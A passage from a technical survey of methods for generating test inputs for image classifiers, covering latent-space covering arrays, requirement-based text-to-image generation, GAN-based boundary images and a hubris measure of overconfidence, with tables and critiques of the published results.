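$$0\le s_1\le 0.67^2,\qquad 0.67^2\le s_2\le 3.255^2,\qquad 2.898^2\le s_1+s_2\le 3.255^2.$$

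These conditions are all linear in $s_1$ and $s_2$, so they are easy to solve. The solver returns 0.04 and 9, and taking square roots and restoring the signs gives the vector (−0.2, 3). The array excludes rows that cannot reach the shell, such as one with both entries between −0.67 and 0.67.

### More disagreements far from the centre

CIT4DNN has no labels for its images, so it uses the same kind of oracle as DeepXplore and records a failure when two networks trained for the same task disagree. Dola and colleagues tested it on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, TaxiNet and Udacity, a set of road images from a driving simulator. For TaxiNet and Udacity, where the networks output an angle, a failure means the two angles have opposite signs and differ by more than 5 per cent of the output range.

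| Data set | Failures, normal region | Failures, rarest region |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 768 of 14,658 (5.2%) | 3,145 of 16,073 (19.6%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4,341 of 17,777 (24.4%) | 4,953 of 18,366 (27.0%) |
| SVHN | 5,537 of 29,702 (18.6%) | 7,320 of 29,717 (24.6%) |
| TaxiNet | 1,739 of 13,504 (12.9%) | 2,626 of 15,446 (17.0%) |
| Udacity | 1,567 of 26,028 (6.0%) | 1,559 of 26,071 (6.0%) |

Dola and colleagues conclude that faults become denser as inputs become rarer, although the Udacity figures are an exception. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* makes the related objection that rare inputs may not expose a model's weaknesses.

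The failure rates in the normal region are suspiciously high. When two classifiers disagree about an image that has a correct label, at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. The two MNIST classifiers had error rates of 0.95 and 1.47 per cent on the test set, so they could disagree on at most 2.4 per cent of it, but they disagreed on 5.2 per cent of the generated digits. The limits for Fashion-MNIST and SVHN are 14.2 and 8.3 per cent, and the disagreement rates on generated images were about 10 percentage points higher.

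The covering array is unlikely to explain this. Its ranges are equally probable, so its tests in the normal region should be distributed much like random draws from the VAE. More likely, many of the generated images do not clearly show any class. The VAE receives no class label, and some of its latent vectors produce shapes between two digits, which two good classifiers may well label differently.

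Dola and colleagues inspected random samples themselves. Using FID and two similar measures, they also found that the images their method selected were no less realistic than randomly drawn ones. But they took these measurements only in the normal region and report no human check of the failures. They expect images from too far out to stop resembling the training data, and leave finding that limit to later work.

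Merabishvili and colleagues did the opposite with StyleGAN2 by moving each latent vector $w$ toward the average vector $\bar w$. They replaced $w$ with $\bar w+\psi(w-\bar w)$, where a smaller $\psi$ gives a vector closer to $\bar w$. People accepted 11 of 25 MNIST boundary images without this change and 20 of 25 with $\psi=0.6$, though the accepted images were less varied with the change. CIT4DNN uses a different generator and search, but the result suggests that some of its extra failures in the outer shell come from worse images.

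### How it compares with random drawing and SINVAD

On MNIST, CIT4DNN and random sampling both covered every three-way combination in the normal region. CIT4DNN took 15 seconds, while random sampling needed 100,000 vectors and took 137 seconds. In the rarest region, CIT4DNN covered every combination in 74 seconds. Random sampling reached 88 per cent coverage after an hour, in which it drew 1.5 billion vectors, only 158,000 of them in the region.

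However, that random baseline is slower than it needs to be. The direction of a normally distributed vector is independent of its length, so a program could draw a random direction and then a length inside the shell, without discarding any samples. This would probably remove most of CIT4DNN's speed advantage, but not its guarantee of complete coverage.

Dola and colleagues also ran SINVAD for five hours per data set on a machine with a GPU. On MNIST, SINVAD found 842 failures in the normal region, more than the 671 from CIT4DNN's first covering array. With a second array, made by swapping columns, CIT4DNN reached 1,339 in 50 seconds. In a less extreme rare region, between the central 99 and 99.99 per cent, CIT4DNN found more than 50 times as many failures as SINVAD, but SINVAD does not target that region.

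### Latent ranges and visible features

Covering all combinations of latent ranges helps a tester only if it also covers combinations of features such as slant and stroke thickness. Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) object in *SEFAR* that tests that cover regions of a latent space may not correspond to meaningful changes.

The standard normal distribution looks the same after any rotation, so it does not push the VAE to store thickness in a single entry. Suppose that in the example with three entries, thickness depends on the sum $z_1+z_2+z_3$. The thinnest digits come from LLL, which is test 1, and the thickest come from HHH. The nine tests cover every pair of values but do not include HHH, so the tester never sees how the classifier handles the thickest digits. Strength 3 would solve the problem here by including all 27 combinations, but in a model with nine entries, a feature can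 depend on more than three of them.

Dola and colleagues checked the correspondence on MNIST by comparing CIT4DNN with DeepHyperion-CS, a test-input generator that uses human-chosen features such as brightness and orientation. They divided the values of two features into a grid and counted the cells that contained at least one generated digit. CIT4DNN's normal and rare tests together filled more cells than DeepHyperion-CS and took less than two minutes, compared with an hour for DeepHyperion-CS. The rare tests also filled more cells than the normal ones with only 10 per cent more images, so distance from the origin seems to capture something visible.

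The number of filled cells also rose with larger values of $t$. This is weaker evidence, because a larger $t$ requires many more tests, and more digits would fill more cells anyway. With 20 ranges, $t=1$ needs at least 20 tests and $t=3$ needs at least 8,000. A fair check would compare the covering array with the same number of random draws from the VAE, but Dola and colleagues do not report that comparison for these features.

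### From a written requirement to images

RBT4DNN avoids the question by starting from the features themselves. RBT stands for requirements-based testing. A requirement has the form

$$\phi_X(x)\Rightarrow\phi_Y(N(x)),$$

where $x$ is an image and $N(x)$ the network's output. The precondition $\phi_X$ says what the image shows, and the postcondition $\phi_Y$ says which outputs are acceptable. One of the MNIST requirements is that if the digit is a 7 and very thick, the classifier shall label it as 7. The tester can use only terms from a fixed glossary, such as "very thick", combined with "and", "or" and "not".

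The program first determines which glossary terms apply to each training image. For digits, it measures thickness, slant and height. For driving scenes, it uses a graph of the objects and the distances between them. For faces and ImageNet photographs, it uses a vision-language model to answer questions such as "Does the object have feathers?". It then selects the images that satisfy the precondition, pairs each with the written precondition, and fine-tunes FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, on these pairs. The fine-tuning trains a small set of additional weights and takes 50 to 85 minutes per requirement on average, depending on the data set. The program then prompts the fine-tuned model with the precondition, and each random latent vector gives a new test image.

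The postcondition is the oracle, so RBT4DNN needs neither a labelled seed nor a second classifier. The postcondition can also accept a range of answers, such as any of 59 ImageNet bird classes for an image of a single real animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs. This makes a failure more serious, because a classifier that labels a robin as a goldfinch still passes.

The experiments cover 23 requirements. Six concern MNIST digits, and six concern eyeglasses in CelebA-HQ portraits, mostly combined with a type of hair. Seven come from Virginia's traffic code and apply to a network that steers and accelerates a simulated car. The other four concern ImageNet animals. The digit and portrait requirements use combinations that are rare in the data, generally below 1 per cent.

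RBT4DNN trained a separate classifier for each glossary term to measure how often the images satisfied the precondition. By this measure, 91.9 per cent of the images for the first 19 requirements matched, but only 82.3 per cent of the driving scenes did. Some of the mismatches were classifier errors. Fine-tuning one model on all the requirements together gave worse matches than fine-tuning one model per requirement. Fine-tuning helped most with unfamiliar kinds of image. On digits and driving scenes, it reduced the distance from real images by an average of 75 per cent compared with FLUX.1-dev alone, but it hardly improved portraits, probably because FLUX.1-dev had already been trained on so many faces.

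### Three explanations for a failure

RBT4DNN generated ten sets of 1,000 images for each of the 19 requirements and found failures for 17 of them. For ten cases in which fewer than 90 per cent of tests passed, several of the researchers judged 30 failing images each. They found all the images realistic and disagreed about the precondition in 1.7 per cent of cases.

Some failures were mistakes by the classifier. In several portraits, the person was clearly wearing glasses, but the classifier didn't detect them. A comparison with the portraits that passed suggested that gender might play a part.

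Other failures pointed to a problem with the requirement. The driving network very often failed to slow down for a red or yellow light, but in the failing images the light was far down the road. *RBT4DNN* suggests that a developer might limit the requirement to lights within 25 metres.

Errors in the generator could also cause test failures. One requirement says that the car shall accelerate if its light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in its lane. In all 30 failing images that the team examined, a vehicle was within 10 metres, so the network was right not to accelerate. The team suspected that the generator had not learned the distance exactly, so they removed training images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead and retrained it. Only one of 1,000 new tests failed, and that image did not satisfy the precondition either. The total of 17 requirements with failures still includes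 this one.

The paper reports false-positive rates below 11.5 per cent. These rates count false failures, in which the input does not satisfy the precondition, as a share of all tests. A developer who has to look through the failures needs to know what share of the failures are false. For the green light, the reported rate is 11.3 per cent, although every failure examined was false.

The same applies to ImageNet. Three classifiers with accuracies between 85 and 87 per cent passed 93.7 to 99.5 per cent of the animal tests. For insects, which had the lowest pass rate, the team estimated 2.3 per cent false positives. At most 6.3 per cent of the insect tests failed, so if the team used the same formula, more than a third of the failures were false. Many of the failures shared by all three classifiers were labelled "daisy" or "cardoon", a thistle-like flower. One such image shows a moth on a daisy,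 and *RBT4DNN* lets the developer decide whether the label counts as a fault.

### Features the requirement leaves out

RBT4DNN covers the features in the precondition and leaves everything else in the image to chance. Other glossary terms appeared in its images about as often as in the training images, so a combination that is rare in the training images stays rare in the tests. The paper suggests adding systematic coverage of the latent space, as in CIT4DNN.

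SEFAR deliberately varies the other features. It starts from images on which the network meets the requirement and uses a diffusion model to change one feature that should make no difference. Mozumder and colleagues tried this with the rule that a car shall not accelerate when a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. Changing only that vehicle's colour to blue, green or teal consistently led to failures, as did replacing the vehicle with a truck. They identified teal, which was not on the tester's list of colours, by using a vision-language model to find what the failing images had in common.

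SEFAR assumes that each change leaves the precondition true. If the new truck appears to be 11 metres away, the rule no longer applies, and the network may accelerate.

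## GASTeN, a GAN trained against the classifier under test

RBT4DNN fine-tunes its generator to a written requirement and uses the classifier under test only after generating the images. A tester can also train the generator against the classifier. Dunn and colleagues tried this in 2019 in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, before their work on BigGAN's activations, and *AT-GAN* took a similar approach the same year. Both train a GAN normally, then continue training it until the classifier misclassifies its images.

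The generative adversarial stress test network, or GASTeN (Cunha, Soares and colleagues, 2023), learns to make realistic images that the classifier is unsure about. The images are meant to show a developer what lies along the decision boundary, for example as illustrations in a model card, a short document that describes what a model does and where it falls short. A GASTeN image has no expected answer, so it cannot count as a failed test by itself.

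### Training in two stages

GASTeN tests classifiers that separate two classes, such as the digits 5 and 3. A classifier of this kind needs only one output, $C(x)$, the probability of one of the two classes. The confusion distance measures how far this output lies from the boundary:

$$cd(C(x))=|C(x)-0.5|.$$

Confusion distance ranges from 0 for an image on the classifier's decision boundary to 0.5 for an image the classifier is certain about. The average confusion distance (ACD) is the mean of this value over a set of generated images.

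The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on real images of the two classes. Its weights stay fixed from then on.
2. Train a GAN on the same images for five or ten epochs (passes through the training data), without the classifier.
3. Continue training the GAN for a few dozen epochs with a new loss for the generator. The discriminator trains as before.
4. Draw random latent vectors, generate the images and keep those with a confusion distance below 0.1, which means a classifier output between 0.4 and 0.6.

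The new loss in step 3 is

$$L_G=L_{\text{GAN}}+\alpha\cdot cd(C(G(z))).$$

$L_{\text{GAN}}$ is the usual generator loss, $-\log D(G(z))$, which is low when the discriminator assigns the generated image a high probability of being real. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much closeness to the decision boundary counts in the generator's total loss. Updating the generator requires backpropagation through both the discriminator and the classifier, so the method needs access to the classifier's weights.

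With a high $\alpha$, the generator can reduce its loss by making an image that the discriminator rates as almost certainly fake, provided that the image lowers the classifier's confidence. With $\alpha=25$, an image that the classifier scores 0.9 adds 10 to the loss, and one that it scores 0.6 adds 2.5. If the discriminator gives the first image a probability of 0.5 of being real, the second image has the lower total loss as long as the discriminator gives it a probability above about 0.0003.

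### Realism against closeness to the boundary

Cunha and colleagues tried GASTeN on pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They report that its images were closer to the boundary than the original ones and still realistic, and that some of them confused human viewers. But they had trouble finding settings that gave both a low ACD and a low FID, and concluded that this may not always be possible.

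For his master's thesis, *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Model Performance*, De Jong (2024) trained GASTeN with the published settings to generate images between 8 and 0. The FID was 17.74 after the first stage and fell to 12.71 after 40 more epochs with the classifier in the loss, but the ACD was then 0.42. An image with that confusion distance gets a classifier output of 0.92 or 0.08, so the typical image was far from the decision boundary.

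Some of this was due to poor settings. De Jong built AutoGASTeN, which tries many values for settings including $\alpha$, the learning rates and the number of filters in the classifier. Its best compromise, found by Bayesian optimisation, had an FID of 10.12 and an ACD of 0.34, improving both scores. Further gains in one worsened the other. One setting gave an FID of 11.99 and an ACD of 0.43, while another gave 29.73 and 0.29. De Jong saw that the generator had added noise to images with an ACD of about 0.25.

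The noise is expected given the loss. The generator can lower the confusion distance by drawing a shape between an 8 and a 0, which is difficult, or by adding a pattern that disrupts the classifier's output, as FGSM does. Only the discriminator term in the loss distinguishes between the two, and it has little influence when $\alpha$ is large.

In *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity* (2024), Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues ran GASTeN on a wider range of cases, using five pairs of classes (7 and 1, 8 and 0, 5 and 3, dress and top, sneaker and sandal) with three small classifiers each. They generated 15,000 images per case and removed every image with a confusion distance of 0.1 or more, which left an average of about 2,100, or 14 per cent. The remaining images had an FID on average 250 points higher than the full set. Small sets tend to get a higher FID, but this can hardly explain such a large rise.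 For comparison, Byun and colleagues excluded their generator of runway images from testing when its FID was 157.65. In one case, a generator whose images were realistic overall made unrealistic ones near the boundary, and the classifier was the least accurate of the fifteen.

### A squared penalty

Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues, in *GASTeNv2* (2024), made two changes. The original GASTeN had used a deep convolutional GAN, or DCGAN, a standard design from 2015, but with fully connected layers at the generator's input and the discriminator's output. GASTeNv2 restores the convolutional layers that the DCGAN has in these places. It also replaces the confusion distance in the loss with

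$$L_{\text{GNLL}}=\tfrac12\log\sigma^2+\frac{(C(G(z))-0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

the negative log-likelihood of the classifier's output under a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance $\sigma^2$. The total loss is $L_{\text{GAN}}+\alpha L_{\text{GNLL}}$. A tester can also move the mean. A mean of 1, for instance, would ask for images about which the classifier is certain.

The next table gives both penalties at three outputs, with $\alpha=25$ for the confusion distance and $\alpha=1$ for the Gaussian loss. Both $\alpha$ values are typical of those used in the experiments.

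| Classifier's output | Confusion distance × 25 | Gaussian, $\sigma^2=0.01$ | Gaussian, $\sigma^2=0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −2.30 | −2.65 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | −1.80 | −1.65 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.70 | 13.35 |

Only the differences within a column affect training. With $\sigma^2=0.01$, moving an image from 0.9 to 0.6 lowers both the Gaussian loss and the weighted confusion distance by 7.5. Moving it from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers the Gaussian loss by only 0.5, but the weighted confusion distance by 2.5. The confusion distance pushes images toward the boundary with the same strength at any distance. Because the Gaussian loss squares the distance, it pushes strongly on images far from the boundary and weakly on those close to it, where training can then improve realism.

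Teixeira and colleagues see the adjustable variance as the main advantage of the Gaussian loss, because it lets the tester choose how closely the outputs should cluster around 0.5. But the variance gives the tester no control that $\alpha$ does not already provide. The term $\tfrac12\log\sigma^2$ is a constant and has no gradient, so only the ratio $\alpha/2\sigma^2$ in front of the squared distance matters. Training with $\alpha=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.01$ is the same as training with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\sigma^2=0.005$, and the experiments include both. (*GASTeNv2* prints the expanded loss without brackets, so that $\alpha$ multiplies only the constant. A later paper by the same group puts them in.)

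The outputs did not follow the chosen distribution either. A normal distribution with variance 0.005 has 84 per cent of its values within 0.1 of the mean, but in the experiments with this variance, 51 to 66 per cent of the images fell in that range. This is because the realism term pulls many images back towards clear digits.

### More boundary images, but a worse FID

The main experiments compared the designs on 5 versus 3, the harder of two pairs. The classifiers under test were very small networks with one, two or four filters in the first layer, trained for one epoch. Their accuracies were 91.85, 94.37 and 96.32 per cent. For each classifier and design, Teixeira and colleagues generated 10,000 images using the settings with the lowest ACD.

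| Classifier | Design and loss | Images within 0.1 of the boundary | Their FID | FID of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 filter | original, confusion distance | 2,620 | 9.21 | 5.84 |
| 1 filter | updated, confusion distance | 6,756 | 20.10 | 20.54 |
| 1 filter | updated, Gaussian | 6,613 | 26.14 | 26.61 |
| 2 filters | original, confusion distance | 2,021 | – | 7.82 |
| 2 filters | updated, confusion distance | 4,777 | 20.37 | 20.68 |
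| 2 filters | updated, Gaussian | 5,482 | 28.56 | 28.64 |
| 4 filters | original, confusion distance | 1,579 | – | 11.82 |
| 4 filters | updated, confusion distance | 4,595 | 24.09 | 24.72 |
| 4 filters | updated, Gaussian | 5,074 | 32.18 | 32.77 |

The two gaps arise because Teixeira and colleagues needed at least 2,048 images to compute an FID. The abstract of *GASTeNv2* gives the original design the highest FID, but the tables show it had the lowest, and therefore best, FID.

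Teixeira and colleagues call the updated design superior because it produces more than twice as many boundary images and its FID hardly changes when they look only at those. The stable FID is less impressive because between 46 and 68 per cent of the updated design's images are boundary images, so the subset is bound to resemble the full set. Testers need the boundary images to be realistic, and in the only case where the table allows a comparison, the original design's boundary images have a better (lower) FID, 9.21 against 20.10 for the updated design's.

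The larger yield matters little, because drawing more images takes almost no compute. For the one-filter classifier, the original generator would need about 25,800 random latent vectors to produce as many boundary images as the updated one makes from 10,000, and each vector takes one pass through a small network. Drawing more images would also have filled the gaps in the table, since the two-filter classifier was only 27 images short.

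However, FID isn't decisive here, because it compares the generated images with real 5s and 3s, nearly all of them clear. A set of shapes halfway between the two digits should therefore score worse than a set of clear ones. The updated design might have a higher FID because its boundary images are more ambiguous to people, worse drawn, or less varied. Teixeira and colleagues looked at samples from both designs and found the quality very similar. Ratings from people who didn't know which design made each image would settle the question.

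They also describe the updated design as more reliable because it never suffered mode collapse. The original design collapsed in two of 36 training runs, both on 7 versus 1 with the highest $\alpha$, while the updated design collapsed in none of 36 with the same loss. This result is encouraging but could easily be due to chance, since two collapses distributed at random among these 72 runs would both fall on the original design about a quarter of the time.

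The comparison between losses is even closer. The Gaussian loss gave more boundary images than the confusion distance for two of the three classifiers, but a worse FID for all three. The two losses were also tested at different strengths, so the experiment can't show whether a squared penalty helps.

In every design, the generator makes fewer boundary images when the classifier is more accurate. With the original design, the share of boundary images falls from 26 to 16 per cent as accuracy rises from 91.85 to 96.32 per cent. Good MNIST classifiers exceed 99 per cent accuracy, so the share for them may well be lower still.

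*GASTeNv2* also does not report an important baseline, the number of boundary images the GAN produces before its second stage of training. An ordinary GAN makes some boundary images by chance, so a tester could generate a million digits and keep those with classifier outputs between 0.4 and 0.6. Random sampling beat a search in the experiments by Byun and colleagues, so the comparison would have been worth making.

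### Sorting thousands of boundary images

A developer cannot look through thousands of similar digits, so Gomes and colleagues group the boundary images and show one prototype from each group. They run every image through the classifier and record the activations of its second-to-last layer. UMAP, a standard method, shortens each list of activations to between 10 and 60 numbers while trying to keep similar images together. They then fit a mixture of 3 to 15 normal distributions to the shortened lists and assign each image to one of them. The prototype is the group's medoid, the image with the smallest total distance to the others in its group.

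To choose the settings, they maximise the silhouette score. Let $a$ be an image's average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The image's score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and the silhouette score is the mean over all images. If an image is on average 1 away from its own group and 2 away from the next, it scores 0.5. Scores near 0 mean that the groups run into each other. Across the 15 cases, the scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.52, which Gomes and colleagues themselves call modest. Cases with more boundary images tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.62. They suspect that noise in the generated images is to blame.

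The best case was 7 versus 1 with the four-filter classifier. Its prototypes differed mainly in the digit's rotation, and all lacked part of the 7's upper stroke. Gomes and colleagues then used GradientSHAP, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to the output. Pixels in the upper corner and the middle of the stem pushed the classifier towards 7, and pixels in the centre of the image pushed it towards 1. The researchers conclude that the classifier has difficulty learning the upper stroke.

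A 7 without most of its upper stroke looks like a 1 to people too, so a classifier that is uncertain about it may still have learned the stroke correctly. The prototypes compactly describe where the classifier is uncertain, which suits a model card. Showing that they can also reveal a fault would require a test with a known fault, like those that Speth and colleagues and Dunn and colleagues planted.

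De Jong also uses the boundary images to train a network with a third output, "reject", for images too uncertain to classify. For 8 versus 0, the training set held 5,923 zeros, 5,851 eights and 5,822 generated images labelled "reject", which he had picked by hand from suitable groups. He reports that precision and recall were as good as without the reject option. However, the network could learn to recognise the noise and other traces that GASTeN leaves in its images. It would then reject generated images reliably without becoming better at rejecting badly written real digits.

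### Fifty classifiers in place of one

A GASTeN generator is trained against one classifier, so its images can't fairly compare two. In the later *Hubris Benchmarking with AmbiGANs* (2025), Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues aim for images that would be uncertain for any classifier. Their AmbiGAN keeps the Gaussian loss but replaces the classifier's output with the average output of 50 classifiers. These classifiers differ in the number and size of their layers, and each trains on a separate part of the data. The GAN trains for 100 epochs without the classifiers and for 50 with them.

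Teixeira and colleagues made sets of 5,000 images for three pairs of classes: 9 and 8 from MNIST, dress and T-shirt from Fashion-MNIST, and pneumonia and normal from a collection of chest X-rays, reduced from 640×640 to 128×128 pixels. The 50 classifiers' average output was close to 0.5 for all three pairs, with an ACD between 0.06 and 0.08. After the classifiers were added to the loss, the FID rose from 3.19 to 17.67 on the digits and from 11.77 to 33.96 on the clothes, but only from 17.32 to 18.64 on the X-rays.

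The images serve to measure overconfidence. If an image really is halfway between a 9 and an 8, a good classifier should output about 0.5, and one that outputs 0.99 is too sure of itself. The proposed measure, called hubris, is

$$H=1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\hat y\,|\,\mathrm{Ref})}{\mathrm{KL}(U\,|\,\mathrm{Ref})}\right),$$

where $\hat y$ stands for the classifier's outputs, Ref for a distribution that always gives 0.5, and $U$ for outputs drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Taken literally, both divergences are infinite, because Ref puts all its probability on a single value. The published scores do fit a simpler calculation, which treats each output as a pair of class probabilities, compares the pair with (0.5, 0.5) and averages over the images:

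$$d(\hat y)=\log 2+\hat y\log\hat y+(1-\hat y)\log(1-\hat y).$$

This is 0 at an output of 0.5, 0.37 at 0.9 and 0.69 at 1, and it averages 0.19 over random outputs. Hubris is 0.10 for a classifier that outputs 0.6 for every image, 0.85 for one that always outputs 0.9, and 0.97, the maximum, for one that is always completely certain. Random outputs score 0.63.

Teixeira and colleagues adapted two large pre-trained networks to each pair, then tested them. ConvNext is a convolutional network. ViT, the Vision Transformer, divides an image into patches and processes them as a language model processes words. The accuracies in the table are for real images.

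| Pair | ConvNext, accuracy | ViT, accuracy | ConvNext, hubris | ViT, hubris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 / 8 | 99.95% | 99.07% | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Dress / T-shirt | 98.30% | 93.97% | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Pneumonia / normal | 95.38% | 90.63% | 0.97 | 0.92 |

ConvNext was about 3 percentage points more accurate than ViT on average, but its hubris was about 10 points higher. Teixeira and colleagues suggest that ViT may be the safer choice in applications where uncertain cases matter, such as medical diagnosis.

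### Overconfident, or simply right?

That advice holds only if the images are ambiguous. ConvNext classified nearly all of them with near certainty, with an ACD of 0.48 or 0.49, so images on the decision boundary for the average of the 50 classifiers are far from ConvNext's boundary. ConvNext may be overconfident, or the images may have a clear class that the 50 smaller networks could not identify.

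The small networks may have had too little training to be sure about many digits that people read easily. MNIST has 11,800 training images of 8s and 9s. If Teixeira and colleagues divided all of them evenly among the networks, each network learned from about 236.

Teixeira and colleagues define a universally ambiguous image as one for which every classifier gives both classes equal scores. But the loss uses only the average output, which is also 0.5 when 25 networks are certain the image is a 9 and the other 25 are certain it is an 8. Such an image shows that the networks learned different rules, and a person might find it clear. Adding the variance of the 50 outputs to the loss would exclude these images.

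A second set of digits supports the overconfidence interpretation. Other researchers had made AmbiguousMNIST, without using the 50 classifiers, to contain digits with several plausible labels. On its images between 9 and 8, ConvNext scored 0.97 and ViT 0.92, the same order as on the GASTeN digits. There is no such cross-check for the clothes and X-rays, and most readers can't tell by looking whether an X-ray is ambiguous. No set of classifiers can fully establish whether an image is truly ambiguous, and Teixeira and colleagues say that labels from people would help to validate the images.

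### Why the loss assumes two classes

All these systems handle two classes at a time, so the decision boundary is where each class has a probability of 0.5. In a ten-class digit classifier, an image lies on the boundary between 4 and 9 if those two digits have equal probabilities that are higher than all the others. The probabilities might be 0.5 each, or 0.3 each with the remaining 0.4 spread over other digits.

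A tester could apply the loss to two of the ten classes, such as 4 and 9, by rescaling their outputs to $p_4/(p_4+p_9)$. But an image with $p_4=p_9=0.01$ would then count as a perfect boundary image, even if the classifier gave 0 a probability of 0.98. The loss could instead penalise the gap between the two highest probabilities, whatever their classes. The generator could then minimise the loss by making only the easiest kind of boundary image, perhaps only shapes between 4 and 9.

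Training one generator per pair avoids these difficulties, but $K$ classes form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 45 for MNIST and 499,500 for ImageNet. De Jong allowed each of his tuning methods 100 hours for a single pair of digits, 20 for the first stage and 80 for the second. At that rate, tuning on one machine would take 4,500 hours, or about six months, for MNIST and some 5,700 years for ImageNet. Not every pair needs a generator, since few people need to test a classifier on images between a volcano and a goldfish. But somebody has to choose the pairs, and they will miss the errors in pairs they didn't think to include.

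Researchers with other purposes have built losses that handle many classes. *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Boundary Conditional GAN* (2019) trains a conditional GAN against a fixed classifier and adds a penalty that pushes the class probabilities towards a uniform distribution. In its example with two-dimensional points, the generated points gather near the decision boundary. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) describes a related method from 2018 that trains the GAN and the classifier together, using the penalty $\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P)$, where $U$ is the uniform distribution over the classes and $P$ is the classifier's probabilities.

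With more than two classes, a uniform distribution is a poor description of a boundary. If a ten-class classifier gives an image 0.48 for 4, 0.48 for 9 and 0.005 for each of the other digits, the image is clearly on the boundary between 4 and 9, yet its penalty is 2.08. An image that the classifier is sure is a 4, with 0.955 for 4 and 0.005 for each of the rest, has a penalty of 2.47. The penalty falls to zero only when all ten probabilities are 0.1, and an image that looks equally like all ten digits probably looks like none. This loss suits the 2018 method, which is meant to generate images from outside the classifier's domain, but a tester needs valid inputs.

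A penalty that names the classes avoids this. On a conference poster, Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues, in *Interpretable Generative Stress Testing*, define

$$\mathrm{KLDB}=\sum_i B_i\log\frac{B_i}{p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the classifier's probability for class $i$ and $B$ describes the chosen boundary. In their example with five breeds of dog, $B$ is 0.5 for golden retriever, 0.5 for Labrador retriever and 0 for the rest. A picture with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.42 for the two retrievers gets $0.5\log(0.5/0.48)+0.5\log(0.5/0.42)=0.11$. One with 0.10 and 0.88 gets 0.52. A tester can describe a boundary between three or more classes in the same way.

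This version replaces the generator trained against the classifier with Stable Diffusion, whose weights stay unchanged. At each denoising step, the program estimates the finished picture, runs the classifier on the estimate and shifts the latent vector in the direction that lowers the KLDB. Gomes's May 2026 talk, *Stress Testing Models to Understand their Decisions*, applies this method to a ViT trained on ImageNet and lists the full study as submitted to a journal. The tester still chooses the classes, but switching from retrievers to collies now means changing $B$ and the text prompt, with no new training.

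### Retraining for each classifier or searching for each image

GASTeN needs computation up front to train a generator, while the search by Maryam and colleagues starts afresh for every image. For 5 versus 3, MNIST has 11,552 training images, so 40 epochs of GASTeN training pass about 460,000 generated images through the classifier. Maryam and colleagues allow up to 6,250 queries per seed, so the same number of queries would cover about 74 full-length searches. Once trained, a GASTeN generator produces boundary images in one to a few passes each.

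This estimate suggests that retraining takes less compute than searching when a tester wants more than about a hundred images. But it understates the compute for retraining in two ways. A training step also sends gradients back through the classifier and updates two networks, which takes several times as much compute as a query. One training run is also seldom enough. Teixeira and colleagues tried 12 settings of the Gaussian loss for every classifier, and de Jong's tuning took days. With 12 runs, the break-even point rises to nearly 900 full-length searches, even without counting the extra compute in each training step.

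Retraining the GAN is therefore worthwhile for a tester who wants thousands of boundary images for one pair of classes and one classifier that will not change soon. Developers usually retrain a classifier many times during development, and each new version may need a new generator. AmbiGAN avoids this repeated training because its images can be used to test every classifier for the same pair of classes, but they are not targeted at any particular classifier's boundary.

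A search also gives the tester more information per image. The seed supplies an expected class, and comparing the result with the seed shows what changed. A GASTeN image has no label and no seed to compare it with. GASTeN also needs the classifier's weights, while some searches, such as SINVAD's, do not.

Training a small DCGAN on digits takes one modest graphics card (Teixeira and colleagues used a Tesla T4), but retraining an ImageNet generator for every classifier and pair of classes would be infeasible for most testers. Methods for larger images and more classes therefore leave most of the generator unchanged. Weißl and colleagues use a fixed generator and steer each search towards a chosen second class. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) adapts a pre-trained diffusion model separately for each test case, which avoids large-scale retraining. Its experiments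 cover ImageNet classification, a face classifier with 40 yes-or-no attributes, and object detection in road scenes.

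## Mimicry and style mixing between two classes

Mimicry, the program by Weißl and colleagues, uses the same trained generator throughout and runs a new search for each boundary input. The generator is a StyleGAN, in which each layer receives its own copy of the latent vector, so Mimicry can give a car image the outline of a truck without changing its colour. It mixes an image of one class with an image of another in this way until the classifier under test gives both classes about the same probability.

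### How StyleGAN divides an image among its layers

An ordinary GAN feeds the latent vector only into its first layer. The generator in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) instead starts every image from the same learned 4×4 grid and applies the latent vector at each layer.

This takes two stages. A mapping network of eight fully connected layers first turns the random vector $z$, with 512 entries, into an intermediate latent vector $w$ of the same length. At each layer of the synthesis network, which draws the image, a learned transformation then turns $w$ into a "style", a scale $y_{s,i}$ and an offset $y_{b,i}$ for every channel $i$. The layer applies them to the channel's activations $x_i$ by

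$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x_i,y)=y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i-\mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)}+y_{b,i},$$

where $\mu(x_i)$ and $\sigma(x_i)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel over the whole grid. If the mean is 3, the deviation 2, the scale 0.5 and the offset 1, an activation of 5 becomes 1.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the deviation removes the scale and offset that the previous style left behind. Each style therefore controls one convolution before the next style replaces it.

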